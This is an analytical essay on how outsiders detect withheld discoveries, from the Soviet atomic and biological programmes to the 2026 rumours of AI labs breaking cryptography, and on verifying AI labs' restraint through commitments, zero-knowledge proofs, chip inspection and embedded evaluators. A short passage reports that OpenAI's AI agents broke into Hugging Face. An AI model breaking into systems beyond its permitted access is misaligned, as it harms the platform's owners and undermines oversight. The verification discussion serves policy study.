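Stalin's government had direct evidence of secret work several months before Flerov went to the library, though popular accounts sometimes credit his letter with starting the Soviet bomb project. In the autumn of 1941, the London station of Soviet intelligence reported the conclusions of the MAUD Committee, the British scientific body that had judged a uranium bomb feasible. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British project, began passing information to Soviet intelligence the same year.

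It is unclear whether Stalin ever read the letter. It most plausibly helped by corroborating the stolen documents, which Soviet officials worried might be a deception, because Flerov had reached the same conclusion using only public journals. The government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942. Flerov could infer from a gap in the journals that a secret existed, but spies obtained much of its content. Igor Kurchatov, who took charge of the research in early 1943, found technical information in the intelligence reports that he could not have learned from such a gap. The bomb that the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 closely followed the American plutonium design.

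German physicists could have made the same inference but apparently did not. When news of Hiroshima came in August 1945, several leading physicists whom the British were holding at a house called Farm Hall at first refused to believe it. During the war they had judged a bomb impractical, so their p in the formula was low and they could infer little from the American silence.

The Americans and British made the opposite mistake. They knew that Germany had able nuclear physicists and had stopped exports of Czech uranium, and they feared that Germany was ahead of them. In late 1944, an American scientific mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a bomb. Germany did have a project, but for several years outsiders greatly overestimated what it had achieved.

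### Secrets that held

In 1970 James Ellis of the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed that two people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. This idea is the basis of public-key cryptography, which now protects much of the internet. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers into primes, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. Academic researchers in the United States rediscovered the idea and published it in 1976. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman rediscovered the factoring method in 1977, and it became known as RSA after their initials.

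GCHQ did not reveal until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died, that it had made the discovery first. In the early 1980s Bobby Inman, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), had claimed that the agency knew of the idea long before 1976. Whitfield Diffie, one of the academic inventors, heard Ellis's name and visited him in 1982, but learned little. For some 15 years, outsiders had reason to suspect that a secret discovery existed but could not establish who had made it or when.

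This secret was easy to keep. Few people knew it, and they were used to secrecy. GCHQ made little use of the method, so outsiders had no equipment or change of practice to notice. They also did not expect the discovery, because most cryptographers assumed that secure communication required a shared key.

Outsiders can also notice a trace and misread it. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s with the NSA's involvement, and neither explained how they had chosen certain tables in the cipher. Critics suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new attack, differential cryptanalysis, and found the cipher unexpectedly resistant to it. Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed in 1994 that the designers had known of the attack 20 years earlier, had chosen the tables to withstand it, and had kept quiet after talking to the NSA. The critics were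 right that the tables reflected secret knowledge, but the designers had used it to strengthen the cipher.

The Soviet biological weapons programme was far larger. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, came into force in 1975 with no system of inspection. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, but it had recently created Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of whom worked on weapons.

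The first strong outside evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The US government suspected a leak from a military laboratory there and said so publicly in 1980. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found that explanation plausible. Meselson later led the team that disproved it, showing in 1994 that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the military site on a single day.

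In 1981 the United States also accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for use in Southeast Asia, citing a yellow residue that witnesses called "yellow rain". Meselson and others argued that the residue was bee droppings. The dispute gave sceptics a reason to doubt later American claims about Soviet biology, including accurate ones.

The decisive evidence came from people who had worked in the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. British and American leaders privately pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. That same year, Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, left for the United States and gave a much fuller account.

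In his memoir *Biohazard*, Alibek writes that he had believed the United States was running a secret programme of its own, although President Nixon had ended the American one in 1969. He changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991. Seeing no sign of a programme did not reassure a Soviet official who assumed that any such programme would be secret, so American restraint did not earn the trust of the people whose restraint the United States wanted in return.

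| Secret | Time until informed suspicion | Time until confirmation | Main source of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| American work on fission, withheld from 1940 | About 1 year for Soviet intelligence, under 2 for Flerov | 5 years, when the United States used the bomb | Spies, then missing papers |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ, from 1970 | Roughly 10 years | 27 years | GCHQ's own announcement |
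| Soviet biological weapons, in breach of a treaty from 1975 | 4 to 5 years | 14 years to the first senior defector, 17 to an official admission | An accident, then defectors |

In the monthly example, detection that was certain to happen had to come within 13 months to deter cheating. Only the Soviet spies met that limit, and they were watching a project that would eventually involve thousands of people. The table also includes only secrets that came out. Any still hidden would lengthen the delays, and nobody knows how many there are.

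### The cryptography rumours of November 2026

In *My Christmas gift* (December 2025), Scott Aaronson, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin who had worked at OpenAI, compared cryptography with physics in 1940. He recalled that Otto Frisch had published openly on fission in 1939, but a year later Frisch and Rudolf Peierls sent their estimate of the uranium needed for a bomb only through military channels. Aaronson expected researchers to stop publishing, at some point, estimates of what it would take to break real encryption with a quantum computer, and said this might already have happened.

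By the following November, outsiders had good reason to expect hidden results from AI laboratories. Anthropic had published its attacks on HAWK and a weakened AES in July, and the model that found them was still unreleased at the time, according to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) lists further grounds for suspicion, including a Google DeepMind report that AI agents under human supervision had found two weaknesses in RSA systems with 1,024-bit keys. OpenAI and Anthropic were also publishing major mathematical proofs from unreleased models.

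Hints of a new result seem to have begun at a workshop on lattices at MIT in mid-November. NPR reported that researchers in the field learned of the finding after the workshop. In *So Much for the Special Character*, a satirical newsletter, therandomarchivist wrote that the programme reportedly included a session called "Understanding the Anthropic results", and that the organisers later renamed it "Discussion". If that is true, anyone who compared the two versions of the programme would have had a good clue a week before the rumours spread.

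On 24 November Aaronson published *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), a post about the mathematical proofs. In a comment on his blog the same day, he wrote that he had heard many rumours that one or both laboratories had a fast method for factoring large numbers, which would break RSA. He said he did not know how reliable the rumours were. According to *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026), a Russian-language report, he later struck the comment out and asked people not to cite it as confirmation.

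Aaronson's post of 25 November, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), was again mainly about mathematics, but at the end he wrote that he was "virtually certain", from multiple reliable sources, that the laboratories were holding one or more cryptographic "bombshells". Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that he was much less confident about what they were, and that he warned the story might have changed as it passed from person to person. He later added a note saying that what he was nearly sure of fell far short of a fast factoring method.

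By then others were repeating the claim without his reservations. Elon Musk amplified it, and it turned into a rumour that AI had cracked factoring. CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is 'Virtually Certain' OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography 'Bombshells'* reports that Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, had heard of three separate breakthroughs. They concerned factoring, elliptic curves (which protect Bitcoin) and Ring-LWE, a mathematical problem behind some of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

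On 27 November, in *Every call* (Aaronson, 2026), a comic dialogue with a financial journalist, Aaronson said he had specific information that the laboratories would soon release a major theoretical breakthrough that put no deployed system in imminent danger. He had also heard endless rumours of breaks that would be dangerous if real, but had no specific information about them. He took these rumours seriously, partly because earlier ones about the laboratories' mathematics had turned out to be correct.

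Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had commented on the speculation by midday on 30 November, according to Newsroom America. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that on 29 November Steve Weis, an Anthropic security engineer, posted a link to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers. When the post set off more speculation, Weis wrote that the panel was independent of Anthropic and that his post was not an announcement.

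The title of the main paper came out after Charles Hoskinson posted a cryptographic hash of it so that he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes Hoskinson as one of many cryptographers briefed on the result. A hash is a short string computed from a text. It does not reveal the text, but anyone can use it to check whether a guess is exactly right. Michael DeBono used two AI models to generate plausible titles until one matched.

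Anthropic published four papers that evening. The main one describes a way for a quantum computer to solve certain structured lattice problems, including Ring-LWE, much faster than known methods when the keys are enormous. At the key sizes in use, it is slower than existing attacks, according to the company's statement, reprinted in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption That Protects The Internet*. The review group estimated that the number of operations needed to break today's encryption this way is at least 302 digits long, The Tech Portal reports, though it thought improvements were likely. The other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in less structured lattices. Aaronson's statement of 27 November had been accurate, and one of Guillemet's three rumours had been about the right problem.

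### What outsiders could establish

| Question | What outsiders could say by 29 November | What the publication settled |
|---|---|---|
| Did an unpublished result exist? | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Which laboratory had it? | Anthropic, OpenAI or both | Anthropic had this one |
| What did it attack? | Factoring, elliptic curves or lattices | Structured lattices |
| Was it dangerous? | Aaronson said not imminently; many others feared for RSA | Not to systems in use |
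| Why was it unpublished? | Unknown | Partly: outside cryptographers and the government had seen drafts |
| Was anything else hidden? | Unknown | Nothing |

Outsiders could judge whether a result existed, but they judged almost everything else about it poorly. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, notes that one cryptographer, Nadim Kobeissi, had posted that he had seen a "very significant" result and that it did not concern RSA. His post was correct, but false claims that RSA had been broken were also circulating, and readers with no knowledge of the field had no good way to tell which to believe.

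The number of people repeating a rumour is also a poor guide to its reliability. Suppose an outsider puts the chance of a hidden result at 20% and then hears the same story from three people, each of whom is twice as likely to tell it if it is true as if it is false. The chance rises to 67% if they learned of it independently, but only to 33% if all three heard it from the same person. Aaronson had several sources for his main claim, but he wrote on 30 November that he could not trace the more alarming rumours to their source.

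Speculation continued after publication. On 2 December the NSA told government agencies and their suppliers to move immediately to encryption that resists quantum computers. The cryptographer Dev Ojha inferred in The Blaze's *Is your private data safe?* (2026) that someone had given the agency a second, unpublished result, which made a previously impossible attack on present systems possible for tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars. His suspicion has some logic, because Anthropic's paper slightly weakened confidence in the new encryption and so was not in itself a reason to abandon the old encryption faster.

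But there are other explanations for the notice. The White House had already set a deadline of 2030 for key federal systems, and the review group and Anthropic had both just recommended continuing with the change. thezvi's *AI #197* mentions a joint statement by three federal offices and another by eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, urging a rapid transition. It also quotes the head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, saying there are worse things than cracking a standard RSA key. These statements could reflect a second secret or general worry about how fast AI is advancing in mathematics. In early December, outsiders could not tell which from the public evidence.

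Observers also disagreed about who was to blame for the alarm. Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, called the rumours irresponsible. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, wished everyone had waited for the disclosure. Some experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic. Aaronson did not understand why Anthropic held the paper back after the rumours began, since it posed no immediate threat.

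Anthropic could have denied having a fast factoring method, if it had none. But if a company denies false rumours, its refusal to comment on a true one effectively confirms it. A laboratory with real secrets therefore has reason never to comment, and outsiders can learn nothing from its silence. Aaronson faced the same difficulty. He wrote that he had refused to lie when readers asked him directly, which made his answers informative.

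### Leaks as a substitute for monitoring

The November episode is better evidence of how well reviewers keep a secret before publication than of how often outsiders would detect a defector. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's result within weeks, much faster than they learned of any of the historical secrets, but the company was preparing to publish it. Outside reviewers had already seen drafts, and researchers were apparently discussing the work at a university. A laboratory that was secretly breaking a pacing agreement would do none of this, so its partners could not count on a similar leak.

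The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance per year of telling an outsider, independently of the rest. If 10 people know, the chance of a leak in any month is 0.8%. About 65 people would have to know for that chance to reach the 5.3% that the pacing agreement needs when there are no false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 2% a month, about 116 would have to know.

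The 1% is an assumption, and the real figure depends heavily on how people work and what happens to those who talk. The Soviet biological weapons programme must have accumulated well over 100,000 person-years between 1975 and Pasechnik's defection. Most of its staff knew only their own part, and all lived in a police state. Employees of AI companies change jobs often and write freely online, so they probably leak far more. For example, anonymous staff told Axios about powerful unreleased models.

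AI may also reduce the number of people who need to know about a secret project. According to Martin, an internal research version of Claude found the lattice results. If models can do most of the work on a forbidden project, a handful of people might be enough to run it, so the leak rate would fall just as such projects became more productive.

Leaks would also have to be specific enough to act on. Axelrod and Keohane's first condition for reciprocity between states is that governments can identify the defector. Aaronson did not say publicly which laboratory had the result until 30 November, a few hours before Anthropic published it. A partner who retaliated before then might have punished a company that had done nothing. Outsiders also could not tell from the rumours whether a laboratory had broken any agreement.

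False alarms are also a problem, because in the monthly example the detection rate must be more than twice the false-alarm rate. Guillemet had heard about three breakthroughs, one of which matched a result that a laboratory then published. The other two rumours may be false or may describe results that are still secret, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate for such rumours. Many people also had a motive to spread them, since a rumour about broken encryption can move the price of a cryptocurrency.

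People who share accurate information may suffer for it. Aaronson reports that hundreds of people attacked him online and that one demanded his dismissal, though his main claim was correct and he had stated its limits. Pasechnik and Alibek had to leave their country. Protecting employees who report breaches of an agreement could raise the share of breaches detected, but under a restraint agreement those employees might reveal the dangerous result itself. They could instead report the details to a trusted inspector, who would tell the other parties only whether a breach had occurred.

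## The view that withholding can be proved without publishing

Outsiders who rely on leaks and missing papers usually learn that a secret exists before they learn what it is, and they may never learn why someone is keeping it. On a more hopeful view, part of the problem comes from how laboratories withhold results. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how a laboratory can prove that it has a result without publishing it. Proving that it has no other results, or that it isn't using the one it has, is much harder and requires inspectors.

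### Anagrams, envelopes and hashes

In 1610 Galileo sent other astronomers a scrambled Latin sentence. A few months later he gave the solution, which was that he had observed the highest planet, Saturn, to be triple. His telescope was too weak to show the rings as rings. The scrambling protected his claim to be first while he went on observing. Johannes Kepler tried to unscramble the sentence and got one about two moons of Mars. Robert Hooke hid his law of springs in the same way in 1676 and published the solution in 1678.

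Since the 18th century, the French Académie des sciences has accepted sealed envelopes, recorded the date and kept them shut until the author asks for them to be opened. In October 1939, Joliot-Curie and two colleagues deposited one on chain reactions in uranium, half a year after they had rejected the proposal not to publish such work. The Académie opened it in 1949. Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician serving in the French army, sent another in February 1940 and died that June. Nobody opened it until 2000, when mathematicians found that he had anticipated important parts of the modern theory of random processes. A sealed envelope can secure credit for a discovery, but outsiders learned nothing from Doeblin's for 60 years.

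A cryptographic commitment does the work of the envelope without needing an academy to guard it:

1. The laboratory writes its result down in a document.
2. It generates a long random number and attaches it to the document.
3. It computes a hash of the two together. The standard function SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a string of 256 bits.
4. It publishes the hash in a place where nobody can later change the date, such as a newspaper.
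5. When it wants to prove what it had, it releases the document and the random number. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare.

Nobody knows how to find a second document with the same SHA-256 hash, so the laboratory cannot swap in a different result later. An anagram gives less protection, since a long one can have several solutions. The random number stops outsiders from testing guesses the way Michael DeBono tested guesses at the title of Anthropic's lattice paper. A computer that tests a billion guesses a second gets through a trillion titles in 17 minutes, but it cannot feasibly guess a 256-bit random number as well.

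An opened commitment is strong evidence that a party has kept a restraint agreement. In the earlier example, a year of silence raised a rival's confidence in a laboratory's restraint only from 50% to 65%. If the laboratory then shows the rival a dangerous result that it sealed a year ago, the rival can be almost certain of that restraint, because an unrestrained laboratory would have published the result.

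A laboratory could also seal its reasons on the day it decides to withhold something, so that it cannot invent better ones afterwards. This works only if it must eventually open everything it seals. Otherwise it could seal one memo about public safety and another about commercial advantage, and later open whichever suited it.

However, readers cannot tell a hash from a made-up string until someone reveals the document behind it, which is what the laboratory wanted to withhold. A zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems.

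### Google's secret circuits

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again. She says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

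In March 2026 researchers at Google and three other institutions used such a proof to announce a new scientific result. Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, wrote that he had never seen this done before. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, had found a way for a quantum computer to break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin and much else with fewer computing resources. No existing quantum computer is large enough for the attack. They argued that researchers should stop publishing the details of such attacks, because replacing the vulnerable cryptography is slow, but keep publishing reliable estimates of the resources they require, so that defenders know how urgent the change is. They also worried that estimates without evidence would look unscientific, and that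 unfounded alarm could damage a currency that depends on public confidence.

Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, gives a less formal account of the decision. Craig Gidney, a member of the Google team, found the improvement around the middle of 2025 and intended to publish it, as he had with similar work. This time he met objections, and the proof was a compromise. One reader of Aaronson's blog asked whether Google was simply protecting its intellectual property. A zero-knowledge proof cannot settle that, because it shows that Google has the improvement but not why Google is withholding it.

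The proof concerns a single step of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve called secp256k1. This step accounts for most of the cost. Babbush and colleagues proved that they possess two circuits, each a fixed sequence of elementary operations with a published SHA-256 hash:

- One uses at most 1,175 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes.
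- The other uses at most 1,425 logical qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates.

Each circuit has at most 17 million operations in total and gave the right answer on all 9,024 test inputs.

To produce the proof, the team wrote a program that reads a secret circuit, computes its hash, simulates it on the test inputs and counts its gates and qubits. They ran the program inside SP1, software from Succinct Labs that proves a program ran correctly on a given input. SP1's basic proofs do not fully hide the input, so the team wrapped the result in a second kind of proof, Groth16, which does. The team acknowledges the irony that a large enough quantum computer could forge this second proof, because Groth16 relies on elliptic curves.

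If the team had picked its own test inputs, it could have selected ones that a faulty circuit happened to pass. The program therefore derives the tests from the circuit, and changing a single gate changes all of them. The probability that a circuit wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests is at most 0.99 to the power 9,024, or about 1 in 2^130. Nobody could try enough altered circuits to find a faulty one that passes. The attack still works if the circuit makes occasional errors, so the team did not need to prove that it makes none.

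The number of gates in the whole attack follows by arithmetic. The attack needs 28 point additions, each with another 3 × 2^16 gates for looking up values in tables. For the first circuit this gives 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608), or about 81 million gates, and for the second about 64 million. The paper gives upper limits of 90 million and 70 million. Its most alarming estimate is that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could break a key in about nine minutes. That estimate also depends on assumptions about future hardware, which the proof does not cover.

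The team says the form of the statement reveals two things about their method. They run an ordinary reversible circuit on the quantum computer, and they process the key in blocks of bits, a technique called windowed arithmetic. They did not think either would help an attacker, since recent papers had used both.

In April 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits reported in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* that flaws in the checking program had let the firm forge a proof. The forgery did not affect Google's scientific claims, and Google has since prevented such forgeries. But it shows that readers of these proofs must trust software where they once trusted experts.

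### How long the method stayed secret

Aaronson doubted from the start that the proof would protect the circuits for long, because other groups now knew that something better existed and might soon find it. The cryptographers and security researchers he most respected rejected his comparison with the fission physicists of 1940. They told him that they had learned from decades of experience to publish, and that frightening people who still used vulnerable systems might be what was needed.

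Others were already guessing at the method. In the thread *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, on a mailing list about quantum-resistant cryptography, Marcel Tiepelt wrote on 2 April 2026 that the figures were not so surprising. He thought they probably came from optimizations like those in a 2025 paper on breaking RSA.

About two months after Google's announcement, Schrottenloher (2026) published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, which gives circuits with about 1.5% more qubits and roughly a tenth fewer gates than Google's, along with the code to build them. According to Gidney, Schrottenloher had read the Google team's earlier papers and inferred the method. Four months before the proof, the team had published a more compact way to multiply numbers on a quantum computer for a different purpose, and multiplication is the most expensive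 part of point addition. Gidney writes that the team had not expected the secret to last the year.

*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than 100 participants and their AI agents tried to shrink a point-addition circuit, building on one another's published solutions. The contest scored each circuit by multiplying its number of qubits by its number of gates. By 26 July, participants had reduced the score by 86%, to less than half of Google's figure. The contest set a slightly easier task than the attack requires, so Long and colleagues also built a variant suited to the attack.

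| Circuit for one point addition | Made public | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | March 2026, proof only | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates | March 2026, proof only | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | June 2026, in full | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | June 2026, in full | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| ECDSA.Fail, variant for the attack | September 2026, in full | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

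The circuit in the last row beats both of Google's on both measures, but the comparison is not exact. Long and colleagues caution that the circuits have different interfaces and that their designers count resources differently. Their variant also makes more mistakes. It was right on 99.809% of 100,000 random inputs, which is good enough for an attack, but a circuit with that success rate would have only about a 1 in 30 million chance of passing all of Google's tests.

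Other researchers improved on different parts of the problem. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) gives a circuit with 835 logical qubits, though its main cost formula implies about 2.2 billion gates for the full attack. By November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) could start from a published design for the whole attack with about 1,450 logical qubits and 40 million gates. Google's limit for a similar number of qubits had been 70 million gates.

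Gidney now thinks the team should have published its solution. Announcing a secret solution draws attention to the problem, and he traces the contest directly to Google's paper. People also find it easier to solve a problem once they know a solution exists, and criminals and governments can learn from the proof whom to threaten if they want the method. He concludes that the benefits are negligible.

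It is unclear how much the proof hastened the rediscovery. Gidney had the improvement for roughly nine months before Google announced it, and nobody else published an equivalent in that time. An equivalent appeared two months after the announcement. However, one team released a preprint on a related technique within days of the announcement, which suggests that others were already close. The field is also small, and Google's own papers contained the main idea. A discovery with fewer published precursors might stay secret for longer.

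The episode still exposes a difficulty for restraint agreements, because a laboratory that proves it is withholding a result earns trust but also reveals to everyone that the result is within reach. It could show the proof only to the other parties to the agreement, but they are probably the people best able to act on the hint. A pure restraint agreement bars them from publishing what they find but not from using it in private.

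### What a laboratory could prove about AI research

Google's result suited a zero-knowledge proof unusually well because a circuit is a fixed list of operations, every test has one right answer, and an ordinary computer can run the simulation. To prove a claim about AI research in the same way, a laboratory would need a public program that takes the secret as input and outputs yes or no. The table applies this requirement to some claims a laboratory might want to make.

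| Claim | What the program would have to run | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| We have a proof of this theorem | A proof checker | Someone must first write the proof in a formal language |
| Our model can solve problems of this kind | The model, on new problems | Proving an answer takes far longer than computing it |
| Our method trains such a model at a tenth of the usual cost | Two whole training runs | Out of reach for large models |
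| We have no other dangerous results | Nothing suitable | The program sees only what the laboratory gives it |

The first claim is the easiest to prove. Mathematicians can already write proofs in languages that a computer checks line by line, and a laboratory could run such a checker on a secret proof as Google ran its simulator on a secret circuit. Sometimes it would not need a zero-knowledge proof. In the 16th century, Italian mathematicians kept their method for solving cubic equations secret and showed that they had it by solving problems their rivals set. Similarly, a laboratory with a fast way of factoring could publish the factors of a large number that nobody else can factor. Such a demonstration would have confirmed the November 2026 rumour about RSA if it was true, but no demonstration could have refuted it if it was false.

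Claims about a model's abilities are harder to prove. To prove that it has a model that can break into networks, a laboratory would first publish a commitment to the model's weights. A public source of random numbers would then select the test problems, so that the laboratory could not have trained the model on them. Finally, the laboratory would have to prove that the committed model produced each answer, because otherwise its staff could have solved the problems by hand.

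The cheap training method from the opening example would be even harder to prove, because a full proof would have to cover every step of training. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image network with 10 million parameters. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Faster software will shorten the proving time, but DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, about 67,000 times as many as that network.

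The laboratory could instead prove the claim for a very small model, but this would be weaker evidence, because methods that work at small scale often fail at large scale. A trusted outsider could also rerun the method at full size. This would require only the computing, but one more person would know the secret. If the laboratory made the claim public in any form, it would tell competitors that a tenfold saving is possible, much as Google told them how many gates to aim for.

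These techniques therefore help most with restraint agreements, such as a pacing agreement, where the parties need evidence that something did not happen. Under a sharing agreement, a laboratory could prove that a finding it shares is genuine, but its partners would still not know whether it had shared everything.

### Proving that nothing else happened

A laboratory can prove that it did not do something only if it has a complete record of what it did. Suppose it logs every job that runs on its computers and publishes a cryptographic commitment to the log. It can then prove to its partners that no job in the log exceeds an agreed size, without revealing what the jobs were. The partners still have to ask whether the log is complete, which depends on the machines and the people who run them.

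Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check a developer's account of its training runs. AI chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a full account of its runs, including the data and the code. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and test whether the saved records matched a declared run. To confirm the account, they would rerun short segments of the training and compare the results. They would also need to know where all the advanced chips were, because they couldn't sample chips they didn't know about.

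*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) develops the idea for agreements between states. It describes six largely independent layers of verification, which combine security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. A state trying to cheat would have to defeat all the layers at once. But the paper warns that much of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to break it. In July 2026 the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were still asking for such tools.

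Inspectors need not check much. Suppose a cheating laboratory has falsified one training segment in 1,000, and inspectors rerun segments chosen at random. Rerunning 55 segments a month would give the 5.3% detection rate that the pacing agreement requires when there are no false alarms.

False alarms could spoil this, because the same calculation on AI chips does not always give exactly the same result. Inspectors who required an exact match would sometimes accuse an honest laboratory. If one honest segment in 1,000 failed the comparison, the detection rate could never exceed twice the false-alarm rate, and the agreement would fail however many segments they checked. They would have to tolerate small differences and repeat any failed comparison before raising an alarm.

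Inspection of large clusters also misses small experiments and secret data centres, though satellite images and power use may help to find the data centres. Inspectors would struggle to tell whether a laboratory was privately using a result that it had agreed not to publish. The laboratory might use the result in a declared, permitted training run, where the only sign would be a few lines in the training code. An inspector could read the code and confirm that the chips ran it, but would then know the laboratory's methods.

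Arms control researchers face a similar problem, because a state that dismantles a nuclear warhead wants to prove the warhead is real without showing how it works. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes sending neutrons through the warhead into detectors that the host state has secretly preloaded so that a genuine warhead brings them all to the same final count. The inspector sees a uniform result and learns nothing about the design, while a fake leaves a visible pattern. This verifies the warhead presented, but inspectors must still search for undeclared ones.

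### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company. These evaluators could see things that chips don't record, including plans, internal discussions and small experiments. They could also check claims that rivals now have to take on trust, such as Amodei's statement about the postponed training run.

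This is useful to a partner only if the evaluators can report what they find. Amodei said in September that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

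Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. It said it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. Its first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and in September the details of Faculty's access and reporting were still undecided. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It normally removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions.

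The companies reasonably fear that an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a rival. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk. A pacing agreement would have the same problem, because the best evidence that a lab had kept or broken its promise might be the details of the training runs it most wanted to hide.

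An earlier case suggests how editing works in practice. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and outside researchers investigated. According to *Контроль вместо безопасности*, a summary of the Reuters report by the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the researchers' final report and removed non-public data. The researchers said their main conclusions had survived. Readers cannot verify that without the original draft, although the researchers had little obvious reason to say so if it was false.

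If a laboratory can remove findings, its partners learn much less from a favourable report, because the evaluator may have found nothing or the laboratory may have cut what it found. In the monthly example, an evaluator who reports every three months and never accuses an innocent laboratory has to catch about 17% of violations in each period. If the laboratory can suppress half of the adverse findings, the evaluator has to catch 33%. Disclosing redactions helps, because readers then at least know that something is missing.

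The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed at the end of September, does not resolve the dispute. It is voluntary and provides for an external auditor, but РБК-Украина reports that it gives no clear instructions for independent reviews. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for full independence, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against company retaliation.

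One compromise would be to publish the verdict but not the evidence. The parties to an agreement could require the evaluator to announce on a fixed date that the laboratory complied, that it did not comply, or that the evaluator could not tell. The verdict would reveal almost nothing about the laboratory's methods, and the laboratory could not delay or soften it. The evaluator could also publish a hash of the full evidence, so that a court or a later inspector could confirm that nobody had altered the evidence.

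The other parties would still have to trust an evaluator their rival had chosen. They might prefer one firm to inspect all of them by the same standard, but Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

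## The view that cooperation can do without full visibility

Proofs and inspectors would let rivals see more of each other's research, but some theorists doubt that rivals need to see so much. In several models of a technology race, both sides take less care once each knows how far the other has got. In others, two rivals keep a bargain even though one cannot check on the other.

### When knowing a rival's strength makes a race riskier

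*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone equally.

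A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 1, a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know:

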